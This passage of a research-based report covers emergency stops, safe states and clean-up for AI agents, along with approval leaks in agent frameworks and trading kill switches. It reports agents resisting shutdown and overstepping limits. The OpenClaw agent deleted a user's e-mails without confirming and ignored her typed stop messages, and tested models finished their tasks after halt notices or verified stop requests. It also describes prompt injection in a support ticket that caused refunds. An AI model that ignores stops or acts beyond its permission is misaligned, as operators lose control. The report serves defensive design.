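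Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to find out when the leak occurs. Each had one approval step and one to three side effects. LangGraph works in rounds: it starts every step that is ready, waits for all of them to end and then begins the next round. All 577 actions that shared a round with the approval step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds took effect during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval step on its own path.

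The approval request holds back the next round of actions but not the one already running. The other actions in that round are over by the time the operator sees the question, so answering quickly makes no difference. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. Khan also varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action took effect every time.

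The 363 actions that waited show that the approval step protects whatever the developer places after it. A risky action placed in the same round as the approval step is dangerous because it can run before the operator decides. If the invoice company's workflow asked for approval of a payment and e-mailed the supplier in the same round, the supplier would read that the money was coming even if the operator then refused to pay.

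#### Cancellation and timeouts

Whether a cancelled action stops depends on how its tool runs, which the operator can't see. Some tools run on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework cannot interrupt from outside. In all five Python frameworks, a tool on such a thread completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. Other tools are written as asynchronous code, which hands back control whenever it has to wait. Python can interrupt a tool at those points, and asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. JavaScript has no such interruption, and in LangGraph.js even an asynchronous tool finished its work after the cancellation.

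Khan ranks these orphaned actions below the leak during approval, because each case is limited to one action that was already under way. A single payment could still involve a large sum.

The frameworks differ most in how they handle timeouts. In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and the Microsoft framework, an action took effect after the caller had been notified of the timeout. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework have no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the work was complete, then reported a timeout, so an operator who took that message to mean the work wasn't done would be wrong. The OpenAI toolkit stops tools that it can interrupt and doesn't allow a timeout on those it can't. This restriction may annoy developers, but it prevents a false report later and shows that a framework doesn't have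 to leave the problem to the operator.

People often suggest moving agents to a durable execution engine, which records every completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, the engine people name most often, with automatic retries switched off. A parallel action took effect while the workflow was waiting for a decision, and a tool that ran past its deadline completed its action after the caller had received the timeout. Temporal delivers cancellations through heartbeats, the regular signals a tool sends to show that it is still running. A cancelled tool stopped if it sent heartbeats but finished its action if it didn't.

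Temporal's documentation describes cancellation and timeouts this way and does not suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan does not count the results as departures from documented behavior. But a company that adopted Temporal to get a reliable stop would still have to build one.

### How often the leak occurs with real models

The leak during approval can happen only if the model proposes the risky action and another call in the same turn. Khan tested how often models do this by connecting four of them to LangGraph and giving each three tasks, a hundred times per task.

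| Model | Runs | Actions that took effect during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 215 |

The action took effect during the pause every time a model proposed the calls together. When Khan sent the same actions through a gate outside the framework, none took effect during the pause. GPT-4o gave similar results on two other frameworks, with 121 such leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

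Khan picked the three tasks because they tend to produce the leak, so the total of 215 does not mean that 18% of approvals fail in ordinary use. His workflow also placed the risky action beside the approval step, where the earlier tests had already shown that it would go ahead, so the live runs measure how often models bundle their calls. On a wider set of ten tasks, also written for the study, GPT-4o bundled them in 14% of the runs in which it called the risky tool, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek V4-flash never did. These rates are somewhat fragile. Llama's was close to zero when Khan used a routing service, and rose to 8% when he used a provider directly.

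Khan also reports evidence that the everyday rate is not high. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for shops and airlines written by other researchers. Over 431 turns in which the models used tools, they mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a risky action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more risky actions in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

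This caution seems to depend heavily on the task. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, and it issued both in one turn in all 500 runs. Such jobs are also fairly common in the benchmark, where the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least two changes. Paying an invoice and e-mailing the supplier is a similar job, except that the e-mail should wait for the payment.

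Hostile text can also lead a model to propose the calls together. Khan tested four models 100 times each with a customer's support ticket that contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside its lookups 95 times, Llama 3.3 did so 19 times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven times, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. All 121 refunds went through during the approval pause, so the approval step gave no protection once a model had proposed the refund.

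The percentages could be out of date, because newer models may bundle their calls more or less often than the tested ones. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and Llama 3.3 from December 2024, and by December 2026 the developers of all the tested models had released later generations. This doesn't affect the tests without a model, but an update to a framework could change their results.

Nobody has measured how often these failures happen in production. Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports of related failures: six about resuming, two about cancellation, and five about several approval requests pending at once. None of the reports describes an action that took effect while somebody was still deciding. Such cases may be rare, or operators who reject an action may seldom check whether another action has already taken effect. A company can find out its own exposure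 from the harness's logs by counting the turns in which its agent proposes a side effect together with an action that needs approval.

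## What counts as a safe state for a software agent

An operator can leave a stopped system alone only if it has reached its safe state, a condition it must hold so that it causes no further harm. A stop report that lists every action as done, not done or unknown does not show whether the system has reached that state. The EU's AI Act requires a halt in a safe state, but Perez observes that such requirements rarely specify what counts as one.

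### Where machines come to rest

Most machines reach a safe state when their energy supply is cut off. A saw blade without power slows down, stops and stays stopped without further action.

A vertical axis without a brake is an exception because its load drops when the power is lost. DGUV warns that motors and cylinders under such a load may need an additional mechanical brake, and tells designers to include these motors and cylinders in the risk assessment.

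A chemical plant is harder to stop safely. While it runs, the process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and an abrupt halt can let them escape all at once. Perez lists a runaway reaction, excess pressure and a release of toxic or flammable gas as possible results. Suppose a vessel holds chemicals that give off heat as they react. Cutting power to the whole plant stops the supply of fresh chemicals, but it also stops the cooling pump. The chemicals already in the vessel then keep heating up, which may cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent.

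Such a plant needs a sequenced shutdown, in which engineers fix the order of the steps in advance. In this example, the supply would stop first and the pump would keep running until the vessel had cooled. Several layers of protection back each other up. An operator responds to an alarm, an automatic system moves the shutdown valves when a measurement crosses a threshold, and relief valves and physical containment are there in case both fail. United States rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Even when a court halts work at a dangerous workplace, it has to let people stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

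The plant must also reach its safe state when the controls fail. In a common design, a loss of power or signal puts the plant in that state. For example, electric current may hold the fuel valve open and the cooling water valve closed, each against a spring. If the current fails, the springs close the fuel valve and open the cooling water valve. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice in the industry, although the international standard for such systems does not require it.

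This design helped expose malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The malware was built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and investigators discovered it only because the controllers had gone into a failed safe state and shut the plant down.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

A program that isn't running does nothing, so software might seem to have the simplest safe state of all. But much of an agent's work consists of entries in other computers' records, and those computers are still running. Perez compares agents with process plants for this reason: a halted agent leaves scheduled tasks and sent instructions behind, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. Typical leftovers include:

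- **Open orders.** An exchange keeps an order to buy shares until somebody sells at that price, the order expires or somebody cancels it.
- **Locks.** A program can reserve a record so that no other program changes it. If the lock outlives the program, it keeps everybody else out.
- **Scheduled jobs.** A job set for midnight runs at midnight, whether or not the agent that created it still exists.
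- **Half-finished transfers.** An agent may withdraw money from one account and stop before paying it into another.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, points out that such commitments often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way of rolling back.

Developers can build a resting state into software. A database discards an unfinished transaction when the connection drops, and a lock can expire after a minute. A credential can also expire unless the harness keeps renewing it, so an agent that loses contact soon loses its power to act. This is the closest software equivalent to a valve that a spring returns to its safe position when power fails. However, an expired credential only prevents new orders and leaves existing ones open. As in an industrial plant, each part needs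 its own default. If the signal fails, permission to pay should switch off, but record keeping should continue.

### A definition that can be tested

A stopped agent is in a safe state when it meets five conditions. They combine ideas from machine safety practice, database research and trading law, and are not a definition from any standard.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The run causes no new side effects, apart from listed clean-up steps | Outside services log no other request from the run after the stop |
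| Each action has a known status or a flag that marks it as unknown | The stop report agrees with the bank's own records wherever it gives a definite status |
| Somebody has cancelled each open commitment or handed it to a named person | No order, lock, job or transfer is left without an owner |
| The records survive | An investigator can reconstruct what the agent proposed, sent and received |
| Monitoring is still on | A test request sent with the agent's old credential raises an alarm |

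The conditions allow unknown outcomes because otherwise a bank that never replied could keep the agent out of its safe state forever. They require a flag, however, so that nobody mistakes an unresolved payment for a failed one. The third condition requires a named person because a task in a shared mailbox may wait for weeks. Monitoring has to continue because an orphaned action can still arrive after the report is complete.

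Putting an agent in a safe state prevents it from doing further harm, but someone else has to repair the harm it has already done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls a country's energy supply diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants. After the agent is halted, the plants take days to regain their capacity, so the agent could meet all five conditions while people were still short of drinking water.

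### Undoing work by compensation

A database can undo its own unfinished work, but it can't retrieve money already paid to a supplier. For effects outside the database, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund after a charge.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave this idea a systematic form in *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with database transactions that take a long time. A database may keep the affected records locked until such a transaction ends, which holds up everybody else. Their solution, the saga, divides the long transaction into short steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes and releases its locks. For each step *T*ᵢ, the programmer also writes a compensating step *C*ᵢ. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

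- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, if everything succeeds
- *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁, if the saga fails after step *j*

The compensations run backwards because a later step may depend on an earlier one. In the invoice example, a saga would have three steps:

1. *T*₁ pays the supplier, and *C*₁ asks for the money back.
2. *T*₂ marks the invoice as paid, and *C*₂ marks it as open again.
3. *T*₃ e-mails the supplier, and *C*₃ sends a correction.

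Worker D has completed the first two steps, so a saga that failed at this point would run *C*₂ and then *C*₁. Worker C has completed only the payment, so its bank and ledger don't match. This is normal partway through a saga, since other programs can see each step's effect before the whole saga is over. The mismatch does harm only if the saga never continues. Garcia-Molina and Salem also let a system recover forwards by resuming from a saved point and completing the remaining steps.

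#### What compensation cannot do

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensation as undoing a transaction's effects semantically, without physically restoring the earlier state, so that whatever other transactions have since done with the results stays intact. For example, if a supplier ships goods on receiving a payment, a refund returns the money but leaves the goods in transit.

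Compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. For example, a refund may need the supplier's consent, which a fraudulent supplier won't give. When several agents work at once, compensating for one agent's actions may also require coordination with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

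Somebody also has to decide which compensating action offsets each of the agent's actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), the 2025 system SagaLLM creates these compensations when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM prompts a language model to find the compensation for each tool, and the model may invent one. This objection is stronger after an emergency stop, because the operator may have pressed the button in response to the model's mistakes. People should write and test the compensations beforehand.

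Even a well-tested compensation should not run automatically after every stop. A saga runs compensations because an incomplete transaction is unwanted, but an operator who presses the stop button may not know which actions were wrong. If workers C and D paid genuine invoices, *C*₁ would ask two suppliers to return money the company owes them. Compensating worker B's payment would be worse, because that payment may never have happened.

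### Holding back what nobody can undo

Some recent systems for agents try to reduce the need for compensation. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, present a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides when each side effect becomes final. A small adapter around each tool assigns its effects to one of three main classes:

- Reversible effects, such as a hotel reservation, go ahead at once, and the program compensates for them if necessary.
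- Bufferable effects, such as a change to a local file, wait in a temporary store.
- Irreversible effects, such as an e-mail or a bank transfer, wait at the adapter until the whole transaction is ready.

Their main example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then e-mails a confirmation. Atomix handles it in four stages:

1. The agent calls the tools. The reservations go straight to the providers, but the adapter holds the e-mail and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
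2. Once every call has returned or stopped, the program that coordinates the agents seals the transaction, after which nobody can add anything to it.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. It then either commits, which releases the e-mail and makes the reservations final, or aborts, which discards the e-mail and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

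The third stage prevents one agent from acting on information that another is about to change. Each transaction *T* has a logical timestamp *e*(*T*), which gives its place in the order of work, and a set *R*(*T*) of resources that it has read or may change. For each resource *r*, Atomix keeps a marker, frontier(*r*), which reaches a timestamp only when every transaction on *r* with an earlier timestamp has finished. *T* may commit only if frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

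Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the shop tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a 30% chance of an artificial fault at each tool call. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray or duplicate effects. Restoring a saved checkpoint and repeating the calls did about as well, with 16. A version of sagas and five other methods finished between 0% and 7%.

A test using e-mails that could not be unsent showed the difference from checkpoints. It aborted workflows a hundred times for each of five reasons and counted the e-mails that were sent even though the workflow had failed.

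| Method | E-mails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Repeating from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |
| Atomix with the e-mail in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 e-mails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not avoid leaks by blocking everything. Two older methods that also hold effects back had no leaks either, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix's result depends heavily on the adapter, as the last row shows. If a developer wrongly labels an e-mail as reversible, Atomix sends it at once.

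Holding effects back helps an emergency stop because the stop can discard any e-mail or transfer still waiting at the adapter. Atomix also reports what an abort could not clean up, such as a failed compensation or a cancellation fee. The second and third conditions of a safe state require this kind of list.

The five reasons for aborting included a timeout but not an operator's stop. The prototype also runs as a single process, and an operator who killed that process or revoked its credentials would disable the compensations along with the agent. If a transaction contains two irreversible effects, such as the payment and the e-mail for one invoice, Atomix has to release them one after the other, so a failure in between leaves only the first done.

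### The kill functionality of trading firms

Trading firms already face the problem of open commitments, because a program may leave hundreds of orders standing on exchanges when it stops. EU law requires these firms to have a "kill functionality" under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), which became Regulation 2017/589. In an emergency, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a legal database entry, lists the article as applicable from 3 January 2018 with no known changes.

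The kill functionality acts on orders, not programs. Under Article 14 of the same regulation, the firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and it needs another way to manage the orders and positions that remain. A position is what the firm already holds, such as shares it has bought. Cancelling orders doesn't remove it, and selling everything at once could push the price down. Somebody therefore has to deal with positions one by one, as with payments that have already gone through.

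Other requirements in the regulation resemble the remaining conditions of a safe state. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without this information, it could not cancel only the orders of a faulty algorithm. It must also compare its own logs with the records of the venues and its other business partners, in real time when that data is available in real time. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

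ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a firm to combine switches with procedures rather than rely on one button. The firm need not connect all its systems through one program, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately. This is looser than ISO's rule for machines, which requires a single human action. In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors that covers the testing and governance of trading algorithms and touches on artificial intelligence.

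### A separate authority for cleaning up

An exchange accepts a message cancelling an order only if the message carries a valid credential. A stop that begins by revoking every credential would therefore prevent the kill functionality from cancelling open orders. Suppose a faulty algorithm has left 50 orders open, each to buy 1,000 shares at €20, and the price then falls to €18. If nobody can cancel the orders, other traders can fill them all, and the firm pays €1 million for shares worth €900,000.

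The category 0 stop for agents has the same flaw if it removes everything at once, so the company needs two sets of permissions. The agent's own permissions end with the stop. The second, restricted set, called the clean-up authority, belongs to a component outside the harness. This component keeps running after the stop and has its own connection to the outside services. The agent never holds the clean-up permissions, so it can't use them to carry on working.

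For the invoice company, the clean-up authority could cover five operations:

- ask the bank for the status of a payment
- cancel a payment that the bank has not yet carried out
- record in the ledger what the bank has confirmed, or flag an invoice as unresolved
- cancel jobs that the stopped run has scheduled
- release locks that it holds

The permissions used to bring a stopped agent to a safe state should not allow making payments, adding suppliers or writing e-mails. They should apply only to the stopped run's actions, and ordinary code should carry out the shutdown steps without calling the model.

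Designers disagree about whether compensation needs separate permission. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a policy that permits an action under some condition also implicitly permits its compensation if that condition stops holding. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. Implicit permission is faster, and it ensures that somebody has considered the compensation in advance, but after an emergency stop it could allow a distrusted agent to send a series of refund requests. Separate permission is the better rule here. The company can still grant it beforehand for harmless steps such as a status query, while a refund should wait for a person to approve it.

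The clean-up authority carries risks. An attacker who obtained it could cancel every payment the run had waiting at the bank. A trading firm may have placed one order to limit its losses on another, and cancelling the protective order would leave the firm more exposed than before. The firm should therefore cancel only a subset of its orders, and the authority should expire once the clean-up is over. There is also little experience to draw on. *Always-On Agents* found no work in its collection that measured how well an agent's side effects can be rolled back after its authority has lapsed, as it has after a stop.

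In trading, another party can also cancel orders if the firm's own clean-up fails. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to delete them. An invoice company could try to agree on something similar with its bank, such as a telephone number for withdrawing payment orders.

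### Closing the four invoices

With such an authority in place, the company can bring the four workers to a safe state. The stop revokes the agent's own permissions, and the clean-up component then goes through the invoices.

| Worker | Clean-up step | Status of the payment | Left for a named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Discard the unsent payment | Not done | Decide whether to pay the invoice |
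| B | Flag the invoice in the ledger, then query the bank | Unknown until the bank gives a final answer | Pursue the case if no answer comes |
| C | Record the payment in the ledger | Done | Check the invoice and inform the supplier |
| D | None | Done | Check the invoice and inform the supplier |

Someone needs to take responsibility for Worker A's invoice even though nothing has happened to it. If the invoice is genuine, the company still owes the money, and the agent that would have paid it is no longer running.

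The component flags worker B's invoice before querying the bank, so that nobody pays it again in the meantime. It then looks up the payment at the bank by its idempotency key. If the bank has paid, the component records the payment in the ledger and groups the invoice with worker C's. If the order is still in the bank's queue, the component cancels it and waits for confirmation. If the bank has no record of the payment, that answer is final only after the request expires, which takes 60 seconds under the rule suggested earlier. Once the bank confirms that it has not paid and will not pay, the component groups the invoice with worker A's.

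For worker C, the component completes the saga's second step instead of compensating for the first. The ledger entry is correct whether or not the invoice was genuine, because the money has left the account. Reversing the payment is a separate decision that requires somebody to look at the invoice.

Worker D's missing e-mail is best left unsent. It is a courtesy that the supplier can wait an hour for, and if the invoice was forged, sending it would tell the fraudster that the money was on its way.

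At two seconds per action, the component needs a few seconds to flag worker B's invoice, send the query and make worker C's ledger entry. The agent is then in a safe state if the records and monitoring are intact and a named person has taken over the remaining work, even though the outcome of worker B's payment may stay unknown for another minute. If the invoices turn out to be forgeries, that person has to try to recover the payments made by workers C and D and the six or seven that went through while the employee was reaching for the button.

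## Priority over every other function

Clean-up can begin only after the agent has stopped, so the stop must take priority over everything that would keep the agent working. The ISO standard requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to override all other functions and operations in every operating mode. The first edition of the standard sets one limit, which is that the stop must not impair facilities for releasing trapped people. The 2015 edition extends this limit to protective functions in general and adds fire suppression as a second example.

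The limit applies literally to an agent that controls a building's doors, because people must still be able to get out after somebody stops the agent. For an office agent, the functions that a stop should leave intact are mostly monitoring, fraud alerts and clean-up authority. ISO also notes that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place. A database lock similarly protects a half-written record until the clean-up component has dealt with it.

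A rule that covers "every operating mode" is hard to meet in software. An agent may run overnight with no chat window open, in a test mode with extra permissions, or with approvals switched off. A stop that works only from the chat window fails the rule because it can't be used during the overnight run.

### What competes with a stop

At least five things can keep an agent going after an operator has told it to stop.

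| Competitor | Example in the invoice company | What the stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The task goal | The model's instructions tell it to pay every open invoice | Block the payments whatever the model proposes |
| Retry logic | The harness takes a blocked payment for a network fault and sends it again | Cancel the retries along with the action |
| Automatic recovery | A supervisor program restarts the worker | Bind the restarted worker too |
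| Other agents' requests | A purchasing agent hands over a new invoice | Refuse new work |
| The model's own judgement | The model decides that stopping now would leave the ledger wrong | Leave the decision to the operator and the designer |

Ordinary code handles retries, restarts and incoming requests, and a programmer can make it check for a stop before each one. The goal and the model's judgement are harder to control because both act through the text the model writes next. The model may even be right that a stop would do harm, since stopping worker C between its payment and its ledger entry leaves the ledger wrong. But the designer should settle such cases beforehand by providing a grace period or a clean-up step. If the model could refuse a stop whenever it saw a good reason, the operator would have to persuade it to stop during an emergency.

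### Asking the model and cutting it off

A requested stop is a message asking the model to stop, and it works only if the model reads it and complies. An imposed stop prevents the agent's actions from taking effect, whatever the model writes. Examples include ending the process, revoking the agent's credential, and using a component outside the agent to withhold its side effects. Only an imposed stop can satisfy ISO's priority rule, because the model can respond to a requested stop by continuing its task.

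In February 2026, the agent program OpenClaw began deleting e-mails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, without asking her. She had connected the program, which was running on her Mac mini, to her e-mail and told it to confirm before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, and she had to run to the computer. His weblog also includes a description of her screenshot, in which the agent runs one deletion command after another while she tries to stop it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

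The accounts all trace back to Yue's own posts. They agree that the typed messages failed but differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of e-mails were lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction to ask first got lost. This would explain why the deletions began but not why her later messages failed to stop them. The model may have read those messages and carried on, or the harness may have queued them while it ran the next command. An operator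 with a phone can't tell which of these failures occurred, but killing the processes ended the deletions in either case.

### Measuring a halt in the middle of a task

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents stop on request. Each agent had to check a server's health through a read-only connection, which took about four commands, and then write a summary. After the first or second command, it received a notice that the operator had halted the work and that it should issue no more commands. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output, where a server could place it, or as a message in the conversation.

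| Model | Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later repeat | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Once the notice was moved into the conversation, the two OpenAI models detected it but did not stop. They typically finished the job and then mentioned that somebody had asked them to halt. On average they ran about 2.5 further commands. If the four invoice workers did the same, they would complete ten more actions between them, about three of them payments.

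The same two models complied much more often when the notice came before they had started work. When an instruction to stay out appeared at login, GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in all 20. Having work in progress seems to make the models less likely to stop, although the two notices were also worded differently.

These results come from small samples of old models on a short task. Munirathinam also concedes that an agent running its last two harmless commands may be winding down rather than defying anyone. Gemini's result shows that not every model fails this way, but an operator would still have to test each model, and probably retest it after every update.

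Munirathinam then tested an imposed stop on six models, using a simulated task. The harness searched each tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one. This stopped all 120 runs, and the harness did not mistakenly end any of 60 runs without a notice. When the models decided whether to stop, only 28 of 120 runs stopped, 20 of them Gemini's, and the agents carried out 195 further actions. Because a loop that has ended cannot call another tool, the perfect score mainly confirms that the code could handle the output of six different models.

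### Stopping somebody else's agent

A website owner can't end the loop of someone else's visiting agent and can only give it something to read. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests how well this works. It has 550 prompts that give web agents harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data, and 250 harmless tasks for comparison. The text meant to stop each agent is on the second page it visits, so every agent that gets that far sees it. The results are therefore an upper limit for real websites, where an agent might never open the page with the text.

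Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of text on agents built from five models. Some agents could also process images, some had instructions to ignore any halt signal, and one used a model with its safety training removed. The table gives the average share of malicious agents that stopped as soon as they encountered the text, excluding those that had already refused the task. The last column shows how the same text affected GPT-5.2 on the harmless tasks.

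| Text on the page | Malicious agents that stopped at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Text selected by an automatic search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-generated string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around the averages. The automatically selected text stopped 98% of the agents that used Grok-4.3 and could see images, but only 16% of the agents with instructions to ignore halt signals. Across all four texts, GPT-5.2 stopped in 46% of cases and Gemma 4 in 9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences, including the one between the two best texts, mean little.

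The handwritten command stopped fewer than half of the malicious agents and ruined nearly all the legitimate work, which is the more serious problem. A website owner could at best use such a text as crude protection for a few sensitive pages. The result also points to a risk for operators of legitimate agents, since any page an agent reads may be able to stop it.

### Lower rates in ordinary work

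Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) interprets the best-known results sceptically. The models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it, and most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Models rarely fail to comply when a stop request interrupts ordinary programming work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions and observed how models responded. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models, six kinds of request and 150 tasks or sessions. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first have a tool check the request's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one programming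 benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

The last figure is perhaps the most informative, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models, acting as judges, found the developers' sessions much harder to identify as tests than the benchmark tasks. But the method measures only how an agent replies to a request it has received, so it would not reveal an agent that kept its operator from making one.

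Even a low failure rate adds up when several agents run at once. Suppose each of the four invoice workers has a 3.6% chance of ignoring a stop request, independently of the others. The chance that at least one keeps running is 1 − 0.964⁴, or about 14%. Workers that share a model and a task may well fail together, in which case failures would happen less often but involve more workers at once.

Confirming who sent a stop request does not always make a model stop. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Common reasons the models gave for continuing were that the task came first and that they had nearly finished. When one model was warned that its budget was almost spent and ordered to stop, it hurried to apply its fix.

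### Why a large reward for obedience is not enough

If unfinished work can outweigh a stop, a designer might try to make obedience worth more than any task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why this fails on an ordinary utility scale, which gives every outcome a number and has the agent choose the highest. Their argument has seven steps:

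1. Every option has two parts: whether the agent shuts down, and what it achieves in its task.
2. The agent must never block a shutdown that the human has ordered, and never cause one that the human has not ordered.
3. Preferences about shutting down must not depend on the task, nor preferences about the task on the shutdown. An emergency stop likewise works the same way whatever the machine is making.
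4. If the preferences are also consistent and the options finite in number, step 3 makes the utility a sum, *U* = *s* + *v*, where *s* is the value of the shutdown part and *v* that of the task.
5. To satisfy step 2, *s* must depend on the human's order. The agent can receive a bonus *γ* for matching the order and nothing for going against it.
6. Obedience always wins only if *γ* is larger than *Δ*, the most that the agent could gain in its task by disobeying.
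7. With *k* tasks ahead, the possible gain grows to *kΔ*. Since *k* has no upper limit, some number of tasks will outweigh any finite bonus.

For example, suppose each paid invoice is worth one point and obeying a stop is worth 100. At forty invoices a minute, the workers earn 100 points in two and a half minutes. If more than 100 invoices remain when the operator presses the button, ignoring the stop gives the higher score.

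An infinite bonus for obeying would solve this problem, but the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its job from a bad one, because infinity plus a small number is the same as infinity plus a large one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the single number with an ordered pair. The agent first compares its options by obedience and considers the task only to break a tie. No amount of work can then outweigh the stop, and the agent can still rank its tasks. They call this scale non-Archimedean because, unlike on an ordinary scale, small amounts don't always add up to more than any fixed amount.

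The seventh step is the most open to challenge. If the company limits each run to 1,000 invoices, a bonus of 10,000 points is always enough, so the argument rules out a fixed bonus only when the work is unlimited. The argument also concerns agents that maximise a utility, which a language model may not do, so it can't be used to predict how often a language model will ignore a stop. Benavoli and colleagues do not explain how to build the ordered pair into a model, leaving that to future work. Learning the pair from examples of human choices is difficult. If the examples omit whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the agent learns whichever choice was more common and may shut itself down unasked.

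Designers should therefore keep the stop out of the agent's calculation. A harness that checks for a stop before it considers any tool call gives the stop this strict priority with one ordinary conditional statement, regardless of how many invoices are unpaid. Perez similarly concludes that where nobody can assure a stop from inside the agent, the law should turn to permissions and outside layers that don't need the agent's cooperation. Benavoli and colleagues' solution also depends on something outside the agent, since the surroundings must be able to cope once it has shut down, as a qualified pilot does when the autopilot goes off.

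### Willingness as a second layer

A model that stops willingly when told to is still useful. When an agent runs on another company's computers and the operator can't end the process or block its traffic, a message may be the only way to stop it. An agent that stops willingly is also less likely to look for a way around an imposed stop.

An agent's willingness to quit on its own can also make an emergency stop unnecessary. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions and risky tools. Telling models that they must quit when they could not rule out harm raised safety scores by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The effect varied greatly across models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72%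 of its tasks and more than doubled its safety score, while the smallest Llama model never quit and became slightly less safe.

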